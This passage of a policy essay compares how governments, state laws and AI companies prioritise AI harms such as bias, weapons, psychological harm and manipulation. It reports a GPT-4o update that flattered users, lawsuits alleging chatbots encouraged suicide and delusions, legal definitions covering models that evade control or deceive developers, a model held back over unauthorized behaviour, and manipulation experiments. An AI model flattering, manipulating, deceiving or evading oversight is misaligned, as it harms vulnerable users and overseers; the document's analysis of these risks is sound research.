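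In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle gave three reasons for the change. He said that the public expected an institute like this to work on security, that AI systems had steadily improved over the previous 18 months at the tasks that matter most to national security, and that his department was already dealing with bias through other programs.

The second reason fits the principled explanation, under which a harm should get higher priority when the evidence about it changes. But this reason shows only that security needed more work. Kyle gave no evidence that bias had become rarer or less serious, so the case for dropping it depends on staff being limited and the other programs being adequate.

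The new scope also includes harms smaller than catastrophes. Fraud and child sexual abuse harm people one at a time, as discrimination does, and neither comes near the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Almost everyone condemns the harms the institute covers. Kyle's phrase about "deciding what counts" suggests that he saw bias as different because people disagree about it, and agreement is the second of Swierstra's tests for a hard impact. The British government seems to have given agreement about values more weight than the size of the harm.

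Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that the change worried him (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute (2025), an American group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that putting commercial AI models into military systems creates security risks because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. AI Now thus accepted security as the standard and questioned whether the government was applying it to its own work.

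### American guidance narrows

American policy had been broader still. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks of every kind. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's four functions: an organization assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out who a system could affect, measures how likely and serious the effects are, and acts on the results. The framework lists fairness, safety and security among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. A 2024 supplement on generative AI covered twelve risks, including harmful bias and information about weapons, without ranking them.

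A 2024 White House memorandum set binding rules for the federal government's own use of AI. Agencies had to identify systems that affected people's safety, such as self-driving vehicles, and systems that affected their rights, such as software for hiring or welfare decisions. Irigoyen and colleagues note that both kinds had to pass a risk assessment before an agency could use them. The memorandum therefore required the same check for unfair decisions as for physical dangers. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 but kept special rules for systems with significant effects on either rights or safety.

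In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and on foreign influence through other countries' AI. If "demonstrable" means that someone has shown the harm happening, the word fits bias better than biological weapons. *Gender Shades* had demonstrated unequal error rates in commercial products seven years earlier, whereas the evidence about AI and pathogens came mostly from tests of models' knowledge.

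The next month, in its AI plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. An executive order issued the same day instructed federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Neutrality is at least as contested as fairness and no easier to measure. The government still made it a condition of purchase, so it did not oppose strict rules for soft harms in general but had replaced one view of what makes a model biased with another.

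### The fear of looking partisan

Some people had warned that including bias would make AI safety a political target. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported on a panel held that March by a White House advisory committee. One attendee worried that if political subjects such as content moderation were combined with barely partisan ones such as bioweapons, conservatives might come to regard all of it as "woke AI". The panel met shortly after Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates feared that such episodes were hurting the whole field.

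Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to lend fairly were different problems, and he wanted separate names for them. He also suspected bias researchers of broadening the term "safety" to end work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, thought the narrow meaning was the newer one. She told Albergotti that safety work at universities and technology companies had always been broad, and that the British institute had tried to restrict it to technical problems with future systems. She said American policy also covered fraud against older people, young people's mental health and the surveillance of workers, all of which had some bipartisan support.

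Nelson's examples weaken the assumption that social harms are partisan and security is not. The British institute now works on fraud, for instance. Whether the parties divide over a harm depends on the particular harm and on what is in the news.

Events since then only partly support the warning. Federal guidance dropped misinformation and diversity after the presidency changed hands, as the panel's attendee might have expected. But the American institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks survived, even though its 2024 remit was broad enough to include privacy and job skills. The institute's name no longer includes the word "safety".

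In Britain, a Labour government dropped bias from its AI institute's work. Three days before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that governments were too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune described Kyle's remarks as very similar in tone. Kyle did not mention American pressure, and the timing alone can't prove that it influenced him. If it did, bias lost priority for a reason unrelated to how severe, measurable or reversible it is. An official can think discrimination is a serious harm and still drop work on it to protect the rest of an institute's budget.

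### Catastrophe in three state laws

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has several parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

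- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The legislature also excluded information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, which puts the idea of marginal risk into law.

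Some hypothetical cases show what each part of the definition excludes. In the third, each person loses $15,000, as in the earlier hiring tool example, but a single faulty update deprives 80,000 people of a job, for a total loss of $1.2 billion.

| Case | Large enough? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with a virus that seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
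| An AI agent acting alone steals $1.1 billion from a bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty update makes a hiring model reject 80,000 women | Doubtful, since lost wages may not count as property | Arguably | No | No |
| A model recommends a fatal dose for 60 hospital patients | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| AI agents run 1,000 separate scams that take $2 million each | Yes, in total | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |

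The hiring case doesn't meet the definition, however large the loss, because discrimination is not on the list of conduct. The death count and dollar figure apply only to harms from the listed conduct, so they aren't neutral measures of severity. The hospital case falls outside the definition for the same reason, even though 60 deaths are a hard harm. The definition therefore favors the dangers that security specialists and the AI safety community had described in their threat models, rather than hard harms in general, and leaves out ordinary mistakes even when they kill people.

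The single-incident rule matters most for scams. Meta lists mass fraud among its catastrophic outcomes, but California's definition may never cover an AI system that defrauds thousands of people separately. New York's version of the law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also specifies that a fall in share value is not a loss of property. If a model spread a false report that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, the investors' losses would not count.

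The reporting threshold is lower for loss of control. A developer must report any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It must also report a model that deceives its own developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. California's legislators were thus willing to act on early signs of a harm they considered grave enough, but the act does not require developers to report large gaps in how a model treats men and women.

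SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits the law's purpose of overseeing a few very large developers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Many biased hiring tools come from smaller firms. A short list of risks also lets a company know in advance what it must assess. These are reasons to write a separate law on discrimination, but they don't justify leaving a frontier model's own bias out of reporting.

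Each large developer must publish a framework that sets its own thresholds, explain how it will respond when a model reaches them, and follow what it has published. The state does not decide which models are safe enough to release. The legislature noted that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers. It turned their voluntary promises into legal duties and kept the same basic subjects: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In this case, the list of risks existed before the law, as the historical explanation predicts.

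### Three laws from one template

New York and Illinois adopted almost the same definition, but not independently. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that used much of California's text and kept some of the original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

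Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed the third law in July 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that people thinking independently would rank the harms this way. It shows that legislators prefer to copy a text that a large state has already passed and companies already follow.

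The states changed the details. A large developer has 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Illinois added a yearly audit from 2028. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Outside auditors have also checked hiring software for bias under a New York City law, but the Illinois auditors will check only whether a developer has met its duties on catastrophic risk.

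The casualty threshold in SB 53 also fell. The California State Assembly analyzed an earlier version of the bill whose definition required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and by September 2025 it was describing a threshold of more than 50. The lower threshold covers smaller disasters of the listed kinds, but it doesn't add the kinds of harm that legislators left off the list.

### Discrimination in the European code

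The European Union started from a much wider definition. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess "systemic risks", which include serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and society. The act's introductory text lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples. Independent experts then drafted a code of practice to turn this definition into specific duties, over several rounds of comments from companies, governments and campaign groups.

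In the first draft, in November 2024, the experts listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and automated AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved discrimination to a list of further risks that companies could consider. The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These companies must also look for other systemic risks and consider fundamental rights when they do.

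The code therefore still covers discrimination, but a company can conclude after its own analysis that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, which it can't do for weapons. The change happened within four months, and the act did not require it, because its definition stayed the same. A drafter could defend the change by arguing that bias usually depends on how somebody uses a model, and that the act regulates those uses elsewhere. But manipulation also depends on use, and it stayed on the compulsory list, so OpenAI had to cover it in its legal framework after removing persuasion from its own framework.

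### Whether other laws already cover bias

British ministers and the European drafters relied on the division of labor, as do many people who want to keep AI safety narrow. Albergotti draws a comparison with the workplace, where the American agency that protects workers from physical injury does not also handle discrimination or retraining. He thinks it would do its job worse if it had to. New York's legislators stated that the RAISE Act adds to a company's other legal duties without replacing any, so someone who loses a job because of a biased program can still use discrimination law.

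Irigoyen and colleagues explain that Europe's AI Act classes software for hiring and credit decisions as high-risk. Before selling such software, a provider must set up a documented process for finding and reducing risks throughout the software's life, and show that it meets standards for data quality, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. On paper, these requirements are stricter than the American laws on catastrophe, which leave the release decision to the company.

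Since 2019, Canada has had an even closer equivalent of a safety framework, which covers decisions that the federal government automates. Officials answer 51 questions about a system's risks and 34 about its safeguards, and the score puts the system in one of four levels. Level I systems need only basic documentation, while Level IV systems, which cover matters such as immigration and parole, need a review by outside experts, a human who can override them, plain-language explanations and a new certification every year. The Treasury Board can suspend a project that ignores the process. Thresholds for unfair treatment can therefore trigger safeguards, provided that somebody knows what the system is for. However, the rules apply only to the government's own projects, and officials score their own systems.

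The workplace comparison works because the United States has a separate agency for job discrimination, with investigators and the power to sue. The defense of separating bias from security depends on how well another body handles bias, and in Britain that body is harder to identify. Kyle named a competition that funds work on bias and a program on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems are trustworthy), but neither is a regulator. British equality law does apply to employers who use AI, but equality officials lack the institute's access to new models before release. No other public body gained that access when the government told the institute not to focus on bias.

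Parliament's researchers still count bias as an AI safety problem. Their October briefing, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities. It also reports that the government had not introduced the binding law on powerful AI that Labour promised in 2024. The government had taken new powers to regulate AI safety, particularly over illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

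Existing law also covers the harms that governments kept. Murder, extortion, theft and hacking were crimes long before SB 53, which defines some of the conduct it covers by referring to those crimes. Police forces, intelligence agencies and an international treaty already deal with biological weapons. If existing law were enough reason to leave a harm out, governments would have left these out too. Supporters of the separation can answer that a court can compensate a rejected applicant but not the victims of a pandemic. That argument depends on whether the harm is reversible, which is also the reason Meta and OpenAI gave, and the existence of another law adds little to it.

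The answer also assumes that courts and regulators will enforce the legal protections against bias. In the United States, several of these protections have weakened since 2025. One is the rule that a large gap between groups can be evidence of discrimination even if nobody intended it. The rule suits cases about software, because a program has no motives to prove, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rely on it. Private plaintiffs can still bring some of these cases if they discover the bias.

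Colorado tried to fill the gap in 2024, when it became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. The law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in hiring, lending, housing, health care and similar decisions. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law before any of its duties took effect. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order cited Colorado's law as an example, on the ground that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. Europe's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for hiring and credit until as late as December 2027.

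Despite these delays, the division of labor could still be sound in principle. A government could keep its security institute focused on security and fund a strong regulator of automated decisions, and Europe's design comes close to that. But a government that assigns bias to another body and then postpones or attacks that body's rules has given bias lower priority, whatever its officials intended.

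### Lists from India and China

Researchers who start from other countries' problems sort the harms differently. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), supported by the Indian education nonprofit EkStep Foundation, lists AI safety risks for India. It builds its categories by grouping similar cases, documented or plausible, from education and lending. Bias and exclusion come first, divided by caste, religion, gender, language, disability and region. Dangerous capabilities have a single entry near the end, about a model that explains how to make harmful biological compounds.

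They argue that risk lists written for Western countries miss harms that matter in India. A lender's model trained on the records of upper-caste people in cities may rate everyone else as less reliable borrowers. Such a model could still pass every American test for racial bias. Many Indians also use initials to hide their caste, so even a person's name raises a privacy problem that Western rules on personal data don't anticipate.

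Aggarwal and colleagues also reverse the usual view of which harms are hard to measure. They describe bias, toxic output and false output as observable, measurable and often fixable by technical means, and they put dangerous capabilities among the complex risks that are harder to measure. They count a problem as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could remove it. Bias easily meets this test because better training data may reduce it. Unemployment and the decline of people's mental abilities do not meet it, and the researchers mostly set such problems aside, even though they think some of them are among the gravest threats from AI.

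The items in the Indian list are not ranked, and they depend partly on the choice of lending and education, where the main danger is that someone loses an opportunity. A team that began with virology laboratories would have produced a different list. The historical explanation predicts that any such list will reflect where its makers started, and this applies to the Indian list as much as to OpenAI's.

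China requires a formal check for a soft harm. Under rules from 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security evaluation and register its algorithm with the authorities. Effects on public opinion are as hard to quantify as effects on fairness, and far more contested. The Chinese government regulates them strictly because it cares strongly about political stability, much as the American government adopted a purchasing rule on ideological neutrality.

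A report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, comes closer to the companies' approach. Zeng Yi of Renmin University led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had argued in 2019 for bridging near-term and long-term concerns. The report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), divides the risks into five areas and assesses the evidence for each.

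| Area | Judgment of current and possible harm |
|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Substantial harm already, with incidents rising fast |
| False and synthetic information | Substantial harm already, reaching more people |
| Failures in critical systems | Growing harm, with potentially significant effects |
| Social cognition and structure | Limited harm so far, but it accumulates |
| Catastrophic and existential | Harms beginning to appear, with potentially severe consequences |

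False information ranks much higher here than in the American state laws, which don't mention it. Bias has no area of its own. Unequal opportunities fall mainly under the social cognition and structure area, along with lost jobs, weaker learning and emotional dependence on chatbots. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe these as risks that build up over years "rather than appearing in a single incident", so California's definition doesn't cover them.

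Their evidence shows why such harms are difficult to act on. Employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. But the Bank of Korea could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. An experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students had a clearer result. Students who practiced mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better while they had it, but then scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used one.

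The report recommends responding to a problem according to how urgent it is and how far its consequences could spread. For severe harms that are difficult to reverse, it recommends tests before release, capability thresholds set in advance, and ways to shut a system down. For harms that build up slowly, it recommends long-term monitoring and early changes to training, teaching and support for workers. This distinction is principled, because slow harms leave more time for correction. But the report doesn't specify a level of accumulated harm at which governments should move from monitoring to stronger measures, so a government could follow its advice for years while the damage grew.

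## Psychological harm and manipulation gain priority, 2024 to 2026

While governments were dropping bias from their institutes' work, two other soft harms were gaining priority: psychological harm to people who confide in chatbots, and manipulation, which means using AI to change what people think or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Swierstra had noted that the line between hard and soft impacts can move, and comparing these two harms with discrimination in hiring helps show why.

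### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the chatbots had drawn her son into a sexualized and dependent relationship. Other families sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the deaths.

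The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, his parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

State governments then sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated lawsuits. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states' main claim is that OpenAI deceived parents and other customers by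 telling them its products were safe when they were not.

That charge avoids much of the problem of causation. A family suing over a suicide has to show that the chatbot contributed to it, which is difficult when the person had other troubles. A state suing over deception usually has to show only that the company's claims were misleading. This lets the states include vaguer harms alongside the deaths. They complain, for example, that ChatGPT damages critical thinking, which is close to Swierstra's example of a soft impact, the worry that the internet makes people shallow.

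OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Conservative officials had treated work on bias as "woke", but they were willing to sue over harm to children. Both parties share the concern, though. That month, California and New York joined Kentucky and many other states in a court notice about child safety at Character.AI.

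They filed that notice because Character.AI had declared bankruptcy on October 12. The company attributed the bankruptcy partly to its high costs and partly to "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It owed more than $50 million and planned to auction its assets, with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Families who sue a bankrupt company may recover very little, so the threat of a lawsuit matters most to a company with a lot to lose.

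OpenAI has far more to lose. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the suits to Meta's recent $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The states make many of the same claims against OpenAI that they made against Meta.

### OpenAI's promise to block launches

OpenAI first promised to give this kind of harm more weight before the Raines sued. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it despite the testers'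 concerns. It began withdrawing the update within days.

Until then, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch had "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It tested for problems such as deception and false statements, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

OpenAI promised to change this by treating a model's behavior, including its personality and reliability, as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the best available evidence was "proxy measurements or qualitative signals". This promise was separate from the safety framework OpenAI had published less than three weeks earlier, which covers only measurable risks.

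OpenAI gave a reason that fits the principled explanation. It said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. A flattering model can do more damage if more people depend on it for such advice. But OpenAI acted after the update had gone wrong in public, and although its researchers had already been studying emotional reliance, their work had not affected releases.

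### Users in crisis

In October 2025, two months after the Raines filed their lawsuit, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. It also reported how an update to the default model, GPT-5, had changed ChatGPT's answers to them.

| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August version | Acceptable answers, October version | Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
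|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports this figure for suicidal planning or intent and about 560,000 for psychosis or mania.

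ChatGPT may not have harmed any of these people. Any large population includes many people in distress, and some of those who used the chatbot may have received good advice. To find the chatbot's effect, a researcher would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it. The rates are also hard to estimate because the signs are rare. Suppose 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all 7 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 17 people, more than twice the true number. OpenAI warned of this problem and said its estimates might change considerably.

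The improvement in the tests also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI built them from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version could be expected to score low. On psychosis and mania, the share of bad answers in the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in real conversations. The clinicians, who used the older GPT-4o for comparison, found a smaller improvement.

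The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases. Similar disagreement over toxic speech had made DeepMind's researchers hesitate to set thresholds in 2021, but OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, wrote detailed guidelines and tested its models against them.

OpenAI's effort seems to have improved the areas it targeted. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance show by far the largest gains. The same update raised the score for avoiding non-violent hate only from 80.0% to 85.3%, and for threatening hate from 78.0% to 79.1%. The hate scores had less room to improve, but both remained well below 100%.

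### Whether the tests can stop a release

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard testing for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Under its May 2025 promise, a bad result could in principle stop a launch. But OpenAI did not say what score would be bad enough, either when it made the promise or when it introduced the tests.

The same gap appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra did better than its predecessor in all six of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, which include self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. OpenAI compares models on these tests but gives no pass mark. It uses the word "blocking" for different tests, run before its own staff can use a model widely, that check whether the model stays within its instructions.

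OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model that September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior. A company can therefore stop a release because of a model's tendencies, and bias and encouraging delusions are also tendencies. However, the AI safety community had long worried about the tendency that delayed this model.

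A comparison with an older model also can't show whether the new one is safe enough. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections and parental controls. In October, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had tested the product and found that it failed in five key areas. OpenAI's models may have improved and still fall short of what an outside group considers acceptable.

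At the end of October, about two weeks after the states sued, OpenAI announced that it would give teenagers less practical information about weapons. The company will also publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some influence, but OpenAI had been adding protections for teenagers for over a year.

### Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation

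Changes on manipulation came through the safety frameworks themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its own. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) and cause large-scale harm as a result.

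In the current version of the framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind sets an earlier "alert threshold" to warn that a model is nearing the main threshold. Staff then assess the model and plan a response. If it has reached the main threshold, Google DeepMind can release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This gives manipulation the same formal status as weapons and cyberattacks, but leaves the company plenty of discretion. For instance, it may take into account that rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards.

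The 2026 version also introduced lower thresholds for "significant" rather than "severe" risks. These cover weapons and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, but not manipulation or cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, so its threat model assumes a person who wants to manipulate others. That excludes a chatbot that feeds a lonely user's delusions without anyone intending it to, which is the kind of harm described by the families suing OpenAI and Character.AI. As a result, Google DeepMind's framework has no threshold for psychological harm, which has named victims, though it has one for large-scale manipulation, whose victims are mostly hypothetical.

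### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers distinguish beneficial persuasion, in which a model uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, in which it exploits their emotions or errors of reasoning to trick them into harmful choices. This partly answers the objection that persuasion has good uses, because only harmful manipulation counts toward the threshold.

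The researchers recorded each participant's views on a subject, such as an investment or a dietary supplement, then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. One group had no contact with an AI, another talked to a model that had a position to promote, and the third talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them. Afterwards the researchers measured the participants' views again and gave them a chance to act on those views, for example by making a simulated investment.

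The tests measure efficacy, which is how far a model changes people's minds or behavior, and propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. Models used these tactics most when told to. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so a company can't test a model on investments and assume the result holds for elections. King also warns that behavior in a laboratory may not predict behavior outside it. Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory.

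A company willing to recruit thousands of people can thus measure manipulation well enough to set a provisional threshold. Who does the work may also matter. King thanks both Laura Weidinger, who led DeepMind's 2021 list of 21 risks, and Lewis Ho, who helped develop the first version of the safety framework. Manipulation gained a threshold at a company where people who had studied social harms worked with people who had studied extreme ones. This fits the historical explanation, though DeepMind is only one company.

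### Two experiments on persuasion

Later experiments give a better idea of how dangerous AI persuasion is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. In the experiment, which had 3,160 participants, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21 points.

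The donations result strengthens the case for severity because what people did with their money is better evidence than a change in survey answers. An AI can also talk to millions of people at once, which a canvasser can't. Raising money for a good cause isn't harmful, though, so the experiment shows an ability that someone could misuse but not how much damage they would do.

In the covert experiment, hidden persuasion was about one-twentieth as strong as open persuasion. This weakens the case for the most alarming scenario, in which people slowly change their minds without knowing why. Such changes would be hard to reverse, because people can't resist or complain about an influence they don't notice. Open persuasion is easier to answer, since people know that someone is trying to convince them and can look for the other side. A second conversation might also reverse a 21-point shift in opinion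 caused by the first.

A small effect can still matter in a close vote. If a campaign of this kind reached 10 million voters and persuaded 1% of them, or 100,000 people, to switch candidates, the gap between the two candidates would change by 200,000 votes. Nobody knows whether changing someone's opinion about one economic policy would also change their vote. Together, the two studies suggest that the harm from AI persuasion could be severe in some circumstances but is probably easier to reverse than a pandemic.

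The European code of practice is a more likely cause of Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold than either study, because both studies came out the year after the company added it. The final code, published in July 2025, made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must assess. Google agreed to sign it that month, and Google DeepMind announced a threshold under the same name in September. The company didn't give the code as its reason, and its researchers had studied manipulation for years. But OpenAI and Anthropic cover manipulation in the documents they wrote to comply with the law, and not in their own safety frameworks.

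### Lawsuits over automated hiring

Discrimination in hiring also has plaintiffs and can be measured. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The agency alleged that the company's software had automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women aged 55 or over or men aged 60 or over, so the settlement came to less than $2,000 per person. An applicant had discovered the rule by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later one.

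The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that employers make the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers. In May 2025, without ruling on whether the software was biased, she let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. That group could be enormous, because Workday told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

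Two other applicants took a different approach in January 2026 by suing Eightfold AI, which rates job candidates for employers. They argue that its ratings are a kind of consumer report, like a credit report, and that applicants therefore have a right to see them and correct mistakes. If they win, rejected applicants will have a better chance of finding out how software rated them. Discrimination of this kind now stays hidden mainly because applicants can't find this out.

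The defendants in these cases are an employer and two sellers of hiring software. None of them wrote one of the leading safety frameworks, so the cases give OpenAI and Google, which did, no reason to expect to pay.

### What moves a harm up

| Possible factor | Psychological harm | Manipulation | Discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Yes, including teenagers whose families have sued | Few | Yes, but most never find out |
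| Measurement | OpenAI added new tests after promising to act | Google DeepMind developed tests as it set a threshold | Possible since the 2010s |
| Legal pressure on leading AI developers | Lawsuits by families and states | European code of practice | Little so far |
| Public anger | Strong, especially about children | Less visible | Divided by party |
| New capability | Partly; use changed more than ability | Yes | Mostly an old problem at a larger scale |
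| Result | New tests, product changes and a promise to block launches | Thresholds at Google DeepMind and Anthropic | No threshold at the leading developers |

Ease of measurement is the weakest explanation for why some harms gained priority. Researchers could measure bias long before companies tested for emotional reliance or manipulation, yet bias is the only one of the three without a threshold. Companies paid for better tests of emotional reliance and manipulation after they had decided, or had to decide, that these harms mattered.

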